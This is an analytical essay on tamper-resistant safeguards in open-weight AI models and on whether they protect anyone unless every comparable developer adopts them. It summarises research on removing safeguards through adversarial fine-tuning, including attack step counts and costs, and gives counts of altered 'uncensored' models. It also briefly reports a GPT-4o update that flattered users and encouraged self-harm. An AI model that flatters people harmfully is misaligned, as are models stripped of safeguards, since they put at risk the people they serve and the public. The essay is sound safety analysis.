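# Why tamper resistance in open-weight AI models depends on every comparable release adopting it

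## Safeguards in downloadable models and how long they last

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight AI model. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released open-weight models, while the models behind ChatGPT and Claude stay on servers that their owners control. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings after release to remove its safeguards, and tamper resistance is how much effort, data and computing it takes to restore the blocked capability. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to increase it, largely because they worry that models could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A hardened model, one released with tamper-resistant safeguards, sits on the same download sites as many models whose safeguards are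 absent or easy to remove. Someone looking for a blocked capability can choose any of these models, so the protection one developer's safeguards provide depends on what other developers release.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. They also note that three leading closed developers had just added protections to new models because, after their own testing, they could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. If the gap holds, open models will reach the same level within about a year, without most of those protections.

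### What a developer gives up at release

To limit misuse, the developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, screen prompts and answers with separate filters, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this does not carry over to open-weight models, because people run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor use. The developer can ship a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can choose not to use it.

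The developer also cannot take back a release. Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight one. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. It could stop distributing the model, but every existing copy would still work.

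That leaves the weights themselves as the place for a safeguard. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with significantly more difficulty. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so in practice the added difficulty matters more. Qi and colleagues compare this to safe ratings, which certify how long a safe resists attack. A TL-15 rating means that a safe holds for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools.

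Researchers usually measure how long a model's safeguards last by the number of adversarial fine-tuning steps the safeguards withstand. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it is adversarial when the aim is to restore what the developer blocked. One step is one update of the weights, made after the model has processed one batch of examples. Batches differ in size, so a thousand steps in one experiment can involve far more text than a thousand in another, and some researchers also report the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). The circumvention cost, which is what an attacker must spend to remove the safeguards, also depends on how hard the training data are to get and on the price of computing, which keeps falling.

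### Refusal training

Most developers rely on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves the capabilities unchanged. If so, an attacker only has to undo the refusal behavior and doesn't need to teach the model anything new.

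Refusal safeguards break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, according to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). Unlearning methods go further by trying to scramble hazardous knowledge the model has already acquired, but Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning.

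### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues set out in 2024 to do better with a method they called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard already in place, for example one that has unlearned weapons-related biology. The training then simulates fine-tuning attacks on the model again and again, checks how the attacked version performs, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next attack achieves less. In simplified form the training looks for weights θ that minimise

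λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a sample of attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model still fails on the hazardous material, and L_retain is low when the model still handles ordinary text well before any attack. The two λs balance safety against usefulness. Without the L_retain term, the problem would be trivial, since a model overwritten with noise resists tampering perfectly.

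The defence depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When the team maximised the attacker's training error, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker's training recovered in later steps. The defence held throughout the simulated attack when they instead rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the hazardous text.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed a limited attacker, who might fine-tune for 500 steps, for example, but would not spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, because that much money could train a model without safeguards. They tested their method against up to 26 such attacks and reported that it resisted them for hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues, who later examined the method, wrote that it was claimed to resist up to 5,000 steps.

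### What happened when others tested the claims

Qi and colleagues tested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, using the weights their developers had published and only the kinds of attack the developers claimed to withstand. Small changes to the test set-up, some as slight as a different random order of the training data, made both defences fail. At two of the settings RepNoise's developers had tested, the worst of five reruns left the model almost as harmful as the same model without the defence. Qi and colleagues could reproduce the original figures, but those came from one run, and an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result.

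They warn that evaluations of this kind can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and they ask researchers to claim resistance only against attacks they have defined and tested. Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while tests by outsiders find that the best methods resist several hundred steps.

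*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common benchmark, running nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of them versions of Meta's Llama 3 with a published defence built in. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers searched 40 configurations and kept the one that did the most damage to the model's safeguards, provided the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They set this limit because an attack can leave a model that may agree to everything but is too damaged to be useful. On a harmful compliance scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models scored above 0.74 in their worst case, and the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights) scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone does not seem to help.

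TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But the published TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general test before anyone tampered with it, compared with about 0.45 for the same model without the defence, and few developers would release such a model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

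A well-tuned defence cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, which ran for at most 64 steps on data containing little harmful material. Defences of this type may stop someone who is careless or barely trying, but the tuned defences had almost no effect against the full-strength version of the same attack.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*TAMPERBENCH* covers safeguards that make a model refuse. Its experiments do not include pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model has little hazardous knowledge for an attacker to uncover. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough test of filtering so far. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and some on filtered versions.

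The filter flagged documents that contained at least two keywords associated with dangerous biology, and a small classifier then decided which of those to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

The team tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany hazardous expertise. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, although random guessing among four options should score 25%. The team therefore kept only questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable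 loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the blocked subject, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the same experiments withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened those other defences but did not teach the filtered models the blocked subject.

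This is a large improvement, but the 10,000-step figure comes from the developers themselves, whereas the "several hundred" for the older methods is what remained after outsiders had attacked them. O'Brien and colleagues ran longer attacks than any comparable study they found, and still say that such tests can only set a lower limit on what a determined attacker would achieve. They also say that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

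The researchers who ran the attack put more hope in the difficulty of obtaining the data. The 24,453 documents they used are part of a package that cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably be harder to assemble because it takes people who already have the expertise. Nobody has measured how much that slows an attacker, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

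Filtering also has gaps that more steps would not close. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. They note that a person who already has the document may not gain much from the model. That seems right for a single abstract, but less obviously right for a model that can search and combine hundreds of papers. Filtering works on precise knowledge and does little about tendencies such as producing abusive text, which require no special knowledge. Offensive hacking is harder still to filter, because it needs nearly the same knowledge as defense. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering was ineffective in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suspect that the details of the procedure matter a lot.

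Later work has mostly extended this result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers biological models trained on protein sequences, with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made those models worse at viral proteins and no worse at others, and the effect grew with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also actively suppressed a subject during training, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to bring the model level with an unfiltered one as after filtering alone. Both studies used models far smaller than the ones people worry about. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that nobody can reactivate a capability the model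 never learned. An attacker can still teach the model that capability, and the step counts measure how much training this takes.

### One person's tampering serves everyone

A step count measures the work done by the first successful attacker, and everyone after that can download the result. In May 2026, the maker of a popular program for altering models told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models without their original restrictions, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). That averages about 3,700 downloads per model. These figures come from the toolmaker, and they don't show how many different people downloaded the models or how many used them to cause harm.

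Other counts are consistent with this. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that over 6,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had been altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the most detailed of these studies, lists 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 hold original altered models and 8,164 hold compressed copies redistributed by others, or more than two copies for every original. The study also identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that include such a model, recommend one or use one by default. People can use these applications without knowing anything about fine-tuning.

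If each user had to remove a model's safeguards alone, a defence that stopped nine people in ten would cut misuse a great deal. However, the tenth person can publish the altered model for the other nine to download. The hosting site can delete it, but copies already on private machines remain.

The counts mostly cover models that used to refuse requests and now comply, a change that takes little work. A model trained on filtered data will, once its refusals are removed, agree to requests about the filtered subject but still lack the knowledge to fulfill them. To restore that knowledge, someone has to collect the data, run a long fine-tuning and release the result publicly. This would need to happen only once for each model, but none of the counts show how often it has.

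## The position that one unprotected release cancels the rest

An attacker who can choose among released models will take whichever one supplies the blocked capability most cheaply. If K stands for that capability and C(m) for the circumvention cost of model m, the attacker faces a cost of

cost(K) = min C(m), over all released models m that could supply K

Suppose three open-weight models would serve an attacker's purpose, and undoing their safeguards costs $200,000, $50,000 and $200. The attacker pays $200. If the first developer raises the cost of undoing its safeguards to $2 million, the attacker still pays $200. If the third developer raises its cost to $20,000, the attacker pays $20,000, even though the third model is still the easiest to crack. Once that cost passes $50,000, the second model becomes the cheapest, and strengthening the third further doesn't raise what the attacker pays.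 People disagree about which models are comparable enough to include in this calculation.

The $200 matches a published estimate. Lee Wall's *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* (2026) looks at the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, the strongest published defence Wall could find, and puts the computing cost of the 10,000 fine-tuning steps run against them at about $200. The estimate leaves out the cost of the data and covers models of about 7 billion parameters. Wall knows of no published measurement of how the cost grows with model size, and adds that safeguards have no clear breaking point. Nobody can yet reliably estimate C(m) for a large model, but the argument only needs one model to be much cheaper to crack than the others.

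In a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wall also argues that even a near-perfect safeguard would protect people only if developers chose to adopt it or governments required it, "both of which suffer from single-defector problems". Wall asks what would make developers around the world adopt such a safeguard but does not answer. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s, and their results are less pessimistic than Wall's phrase, at least under some conditions.

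### How contributions combine

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. Economists usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described other possibilities, including one in which the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody. His 1985 correction to that paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives this weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is what everyone gets. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's work, and explains them using the walls of a city.

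| Rule | What everyone gets | The city's defences | Who contributes if nobody coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, as strong as the total work put into it | Only the person with the most to gain relative to their costs |
| Weakest link | The smallest xᵢ | A wall of uneven height, which fails at its lowest point | Everyone, up to the level the least motivated person prefers |
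| Best shot | The largest xᵢ | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Only the person with the most to gain relative to their costs |

For open-weight models, xᵢ is the circumvention cost of developer i's model and X is what the attacker has to spend.

Hirshleifer argued that the weakest-link rule produces less free riding than summation, even though one shirker can spoil everything. Under summation, a person can do less and let others make up the difference, and in Varian's model everyone except the most motivated contributor does so. Under the weakest-link rule, others can't make up the difference, so someone who cuts their effort below everyone else's also lowers their own protection and gains much less from free riding.

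In Varian's model, person i gains vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. The probability P that the system holds rises with the lowest effort anyone makes, x, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Person i will match the others' effort up to the level where vᵢ · P′(x) = cᵢ, beyond which another unit costs more than it is worth. Nobody goes beyond the lowest of these limits. If all the participants are alike, Varian finds that their shared limit equals the level that would be best for the group, however many participants there are.

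If the developers differ, the one with the least to gain relative to their costs sets the level of effort. Take four developers who value protection equally and whose costs per unit of effort are 1, 1, 1 and 5. The group does best when the last unit of effort adds as much as the average cost of 2. Left to themselves, the four stop where the last unit adds 5, with much less effort. A larger group is likelier to include a developer with very high costs, so Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow. Under summation, where protection depends on total effort, systems become more reliable as they grow because a larger group is also likelier to include someone with very low costs.

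Varian also finds that, under the weakest-link rule, making whoever fails pay for all the damage does not generally work. A better option is a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls below it pays the others' losses if the system fails. The standard also gives people a level to expect of one another. This matters because it is rational for each person to match the others at any level up to the lowest limit, including doing nothing.

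### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in the laboratory. When subjects moved in turn, so that later players could see earlier choices, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. When everyone chose at once, in sealed bids, subjects made only partial progress towards the ideal.

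One reason, from Varian's analysis, is that a person who moves first under the weakest-link rule knows the second person will match them, up to the second person's own limit, so neither has reason to settle for less than the best level they can both accept. People who choose at the same time have to guess what the others will do.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player's earnings rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell with the player's own number. If everyone chose the same number, whatever it was, no player could gain by switching alone. Everyone would have earned most if all had chosen 7, but these large groups ended up choosing low numbers.

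Simplified payoffs show why group size matters. Suppose each player earns twice the group's minimum minus their own number, and everyone considers only 7 and 1. A player who chooses 7 earns 7 if all the others do the same and loses 5 if anyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 1 earns 1 whatever happens. Choosing 7 is therefore better on average only if the player thinks it more likely than not that every other player will choose it. This requires more than 50% confidence in the other player in a group of two, but more than 95% confidence in each of the 14 others in a group of 15.

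Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, also attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what other players will do. Economists disagree about how often groups fail this way, in the laboratory or outside it.

Like the subjects who moved in turn, AI developers can see what others have done before they decide, because anyone can download a rival's model and test its safeguards. But unlike the models of turn-taking, open-weight releases have no last player. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) describes new models with near-frontier capabilities arriving every few weeks. A developer who hardens a model today is therefore relying on later developers to do the same, including companies that may not exist yet.

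### The chance that everyone adopts

If each of ten developers adopts tamper-resistant safeguards with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all ten adopt them is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With twenty developers it is 12%. For a 90% chance that all twenty adopt them, each would need to do so with a probability of about 99.5%.

Whether a developer should adopt depends on the same kind of calculation. Let b be what the developer gains if every comparable release is hardened, and c what hardening its own model costs, including any customers it loses to rivals. Let q be the probability that any one of the other developers adopts. In the strict version of the position, a single abstainer makes the whole effort worthless, so the developer receives b only if all n − 1 others adopt, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Adopting pays when

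qⁿ⁻¹ × b > c, or equivalently q > (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

With ten developers, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, q has to exceed 0.2^(1/9), or about 0.84. Even though the benefit is five times the cost, the developer needs to be about 84% sure that each of the nine others will adopt tamper resistance.

| Number of developers | Chance that all adopt, if each does so with probability 0.9 | Confidence needed in each other developer (b = 10, c = 2) |
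|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 20% |
| 5 | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 84% |
| 20 | 12% | 92% |

The threshold is also a tipping point, because the outcome depends on what developers expect of one another, even though all of them would prefer universal adoption. If ten identical developers all believe that q is 0.9, adopting is worth 3.9 to each of them and costs 2, so all of them adopt and their belief turns out to be too pessimistic. If they believe that q is 0.8, adopting is worth only 1.3, and none of them adopts. With twenty developers, none would adopt even if they all believed that q is 0.9, because adopting would be worth less than 1.4.

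These figures assume that developers decide independently, but they may not. If all ten followed the same industry standard, which had a 90% chance of including the safeguards, the chance of universal adoption would be 90% instead of 35%. A common rule or agreement helps largely by linking the developers' decisions.

The condition also assumes that every developer's costs are known. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011), a draft paper, each participant knows only their own costs. It opens with two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will go to whichever country guards them least. This is close to an attacker choosing among models. In the paper's model, extra effort matters only if everyone else does at least as much, so each participant discounts the benefit by the chance that they will. In its worked example,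 the expected level of protection is 1 minus the product of the number of participants and their average cost. At an average cost of 0.05, the expected level is 0.9 with two participants, 0.5 with ten and 0.1 with eighteen.

Communicating before choosing can help. Barbieri and Malueg find that if participants can report their exact costs, honest reports are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the rest are honest. All of them then contribute the amount that the participant with the highest costs prefers. But if they can only signal whether conditions are broadly favourable, honest signals are no longer an equilibrium. This is awkward for AI developers, because reporting exact costs would reveal detailed commercial information to their competitors.

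### Well-meaning developers who disagree

So far, developers have held back because of cost or because they doubted one another. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can go wrong even if every member wants only the common good. They imagine N people, each of whom could take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The action is harmful overall, but nobody knows that for certain. Each person makes their own estimate and acts if the action looks beneficial. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

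1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In one of their cases, the true value of the action is −1 and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly estimating that the value is positive. With four people, the chance that someone acts is about 50%, and with ten it is over 80%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the similar winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction may have paid too much.

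The release of an unprotected model fits this description if developers honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. Universal adoption fits it too, because Bostrom and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies when one member of a group can spoil something that requires everyone's participation. In their example from Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses.

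OpenAI made this judgment about gpt-oss. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests and fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and released it. Under the minimum formula, this comparison makes sense for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, each weak release makes the next one easier to justify. Transformer adds that developers make these decisions alone, without shared standards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, also finds no commonly adopted standards for when to release an advanced model openly.

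Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own estimate suggests. They can share their evidence, defer to a vote, or ask how good the action would look if they alone favoured it. In one version of the model, each person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two people, or 1 when there are four. In their simulations, a majority vote does nearly as well as perfect knowledge. But they note that following national law does not solve a problem that crosses borders, because the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to permit it.

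Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle in the past might not have made things better, because much progress came from people who ignored the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its criticism of the principle on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could still be real even if it has done more good than harm.

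*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that groups can avoid the unilateralist's curse if their members allow for their own fallibility. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could do this, but doubt that it is practical for real people. For open-weight models, one developer who makes no such allowance would be enough for the curse to apply.

### Where the comparison with public goods breaks down

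Hirshleifer's reassuring result depends on everyone wanting the public good and bearing the loss when it fails. AI developers bear only a small part of the harm from a biological or cyber attack. Suppose an attack would cost each of ten developers $1 million and the rest of the world $1 billion. Even if the ten reached the level of protection that is best for them, as Varian's identical participants do, they would be taking into account only about 1% of the harm.

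Some developers may see no benefit in safeguards. In Varian's model, a participant with nothing to gain will make no effort, and under the weakest-link rule everyone's protection is then zero. People who publish altered models go further and work to remove the protection, so they are closer to the attacker Varian adds at the end of his paper than to a free rider.

In that extension, one defender faces one attacker, and the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost relative to their stake is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter them. Otherwise the defender has to make as much effort as possible and the attacker keeps attacking. Varian does not combine this case with the weakest-link rule, but if one did, the relevant defender would be the developer least willing to spend on protection.

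The other difference is that developers can't recall a model after releasing it. In a repeated laboratory game, a group that has fallen to 1 can climb back to 7 if everyone raises their number in the next round. In the example with three models, the third developer can raise the attacker's cost to $20,000 only if it strengthens the safeguards before release. Once the version that costs $200 to attack is out, the cost of that capability stays at $200 even if the developer releases a hardened successor.

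For any level of capability, then, new releases can lower the minimum but never raise it, and cheaper computing lowers it further. Universal adoption from today would do little about capabilities that existing unprotected models already have. It would help with capabilities that no open-weight model has reached yet. Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action is irreversible, as releasing weights is.

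One unprotected release cancels the protection of other models only up to its own level of capability. It doesn't give people the additional capabilities that a much more capable hardened model might have, unless they can use the weaker model to reach them.

The minimum formula also assumes that every attacker knows about every model and can use the cheapest one. Hirshleifer's correction includes a family of rules for situations between summation and the weakest link. They rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

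X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This is summation when every weight equals 1, and the weakest-link rule when w₁ = 1 and the other weights are zero. Suppose that 70% of attackers find the $200 model, 20% know only the $50,000 one and 10% know only the $200,000 one. Weighting by those shares gives an average cost of $30,140, and raising the strongest model's cost to $2 million raises the average to $210,140. The attackers who found the weakest model still pay $200, so the value of the higher average depends on whether the danger comes from the typical attacker or the best informed.

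## The position that partial adoption still protects

The minimum formula describes an attacker who knows every model and can wait for the right one. The case for partial adoption is that many attackers know less, and even a well-informed one may act before the unprotected model they want exists. The usual reply is that the people who could do the most harm are the ones who will search and wait.

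### Protection for a few months

Imagine that the most capable open-weight model is hardened and that another developer releases an unprotected equal L months later. For those L months, an attacker can't get the leader's extra capability from an open model without breaking its safeguards. If a new hardened leader appears every T months, attackers lack the newest open capability for this share of the time:

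L ÷ T, or all of the time once L reaches T

With L = 4 and T = 6, that is four months in every six, or 67%. If the first leader comes out in January and the second in July, attackers get the first level of capability in May and the second in November, each four months later than if the leader had been released without safeguards.

So far, the safeguards have been assumed to be unbreakable. If someone breaks them after D months and publishes the altered model, the window lasts L or D months, whichever is shorter.

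| Unprotected equal arrives after (L) | Someone breaks the safeguards after (D) | Capability withheld for | Share of a six-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Never | 4 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 17% |
| 1 month | Never | 1 month | 17% |
| 8 months | Never | 8 months | 100% |

A safeguard only needs to last for L, the time until an equally capable unprotected model is released, which is easier than lasting forever. If that model arrives after four months, a safeguard that lasts five months is as good as a permanent one. Refusal training doesn't last even that long, because people can remove it within minutes. Filtering the pretraining data might work if an attacker needs longer than L to collect the documents that would restore the missing knowledge.

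The leader does not control L, which can be short. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. If L is one month, a six-month cycle contains one protected month.

The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the most advanced models and the ones everybody can get an "adaptation buffer". During this gap, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power grid operators rework their security, building new AI capabilities into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner thinks that trying to withhold a dangerous capability indefinitely will fail, because the cost of reproducing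 any fixed level of performance falls so fast, but she favours limited measures that delay its wide availability. Making the leading open-weight model tamper-resistant is one way to do that.

Suppose closed models lead open ones by eight months, and defenders need 15 months from the first appearance of a capability to prepare for it. If the open leader is unprotected, defenders are exposed for seven months. If it is hardened and L is four months, they are exposed for three. If they don't use the extra four months to prepare, the exposure begins four months later but lasts just as long.

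Developers can add to the buffer by releasing in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI, did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Toner does not claim that any of this will be enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive within a couple of years. A group that has spent two years preparing a biological attack can also wait another four months for an unprotected model, so the delay protects people only if something else has changed by then.

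### People who do not look for another model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but highly motivated malicious users remain a concern. The report also describes deleting a model from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere.

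How much partial adoption helps depends on how much of the harm comes from people who would switch models. Say 1,000 people try to misuse a hardened model, and 950 of them give up while 50 switch to another model. If each of the 950 would have caused $100 of damage and each of the 50 causes $100,000, hardening stops 95% of the misusers but prevents less than 2% of the damage. If each of the 50 causes only $1,000, it prevents about two-thirds of the damage. Biological or large cyber attacks look more like the first case, and harassment and petty fraud more like the second.

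Even in the second case, ordinary refusal training is enough to stop someone who gives up when a model refuses. Tamper resistance matters for people who would download an altered copy of the leading model but couldn't make one themselves. If the leading model is hard to alter, that copy may not exist, and they would have to settle for an altered copy of a weaker model.

Such copies are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* started largely from keyword searches on Hugging Face, using 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, that any visitor could also type. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who make this material need not be organised or technically skilled, yet they have found the models, which counts against the idea that only professionals switch.

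The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published bypass tools, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can do full fine-tuning and re-engineer a model, and the best-resourced actors are comparable to a model developer. Ordinary users can also run any altered model that the other three groups release.

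But the same document points out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to run or fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. An ordinary user who downloads an altered copy may lack the hardware to run it. For these models, then, partial adoption mostly has to stop professional teams and people with developer-like resources, who are also the most able to switch to a comparable model without tamper resistance.

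### Crime that has to pay

A weakest-link analysis of internet security predicts far more harm than people suffer. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that most internet users appear unharmed each year, and explains this by arguing that mass attacks must be profitable on average. The name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. The mass attacker therefore faces a defence that depends on everyone's combined effort.

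Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who prey on internet users have limited gains and real costs, so many technically possible attacks are not worth making. He considers protecting against every possible attack suitable for high-assurance settings, but entirely inappropriate for financially motivated crime against two billion people.

The same reasoning applies to a fraudster who uses an AI model, though neither work is about AI models. Suppose each automated conversation costs 3 cents, and one target in 10,000 loses $500. The fraudster takes in 5 cents per conversation on average, for a profit of 2 cents. If the best model is hardened and the fraudster has to switch to the best unprotected one, which fools only one target in 20,000, average takings fall to 2.5 cents and the fraud loses money.

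The margin is thin, however. If the weaker model costs 2 cents per conversation instead of 3, the fraud is profitable again, and the price of running models keeps falling. The fraudster still chooses the most profitable tool available, but by Herley's argument, a slightly worse tool can be enough to end an attack that depends on volume. A slightly worse tool has much less effect on a group that wants to release one pathogen or shut down one power station, because the group needs only one success and no profit. This case is close to Herley's high-assurance setting, and the minimum formula fits it well.

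### Accidents

The argument for partial adoption is strongest when nobody is attacking the model. A company may accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless customer-service data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says researchers have demonstrated this problem with common, benign data sets. It also warns that many applications are built on a few base models, so one flaw can spread widely, and the original developer can't make anyone install a fix.

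A company building a product on a hardened model isn't looking for a way round the safeguards, so an unprotected model elsewhere doesn't cancel their benefit. The gains add up across products. If 40% of products use hardened models, and the safeguards halve serious failures in those products, total serious failures fall by 20%, provided failure rates were similar across products to begin with.

It is less clear whether today's hardening methods would provide this protection. Harmless fine-tuning weakened the post-training defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, and filtering training data does little to prevent accidents caused by a model's behaviour, such as flattering a distressed user.

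### Safeguards as one layer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that no current method offers hard guarantees, but that several can reduce risk meaningfully, "especially in combination". Casper and colleagues take the same view of the methods they survey. The institute sees value even in filters that anyone can switch off, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated users. It also says that withdrawing a harmful model from download sites slows its spread, and that replacing it with a safer version can make the old one obsolete sooner. This weakens the argument that releases are irreversible, at least for people who would rather have the newest model than an unsafe one.

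Layering is attractive because three independent layers that each stop half of all attempts let only one in eight through. The layers might be a model's built-in safeguards, the hosting site's removal of altered copies, and a check outside the AI system, such as a DNA supplier screening its orders. An attacker who switches to an unprotected model gets past the first two layers, since there are no safeguards to break and no altered copy to find. Only the outside check remains, so one attempt in two gets through.

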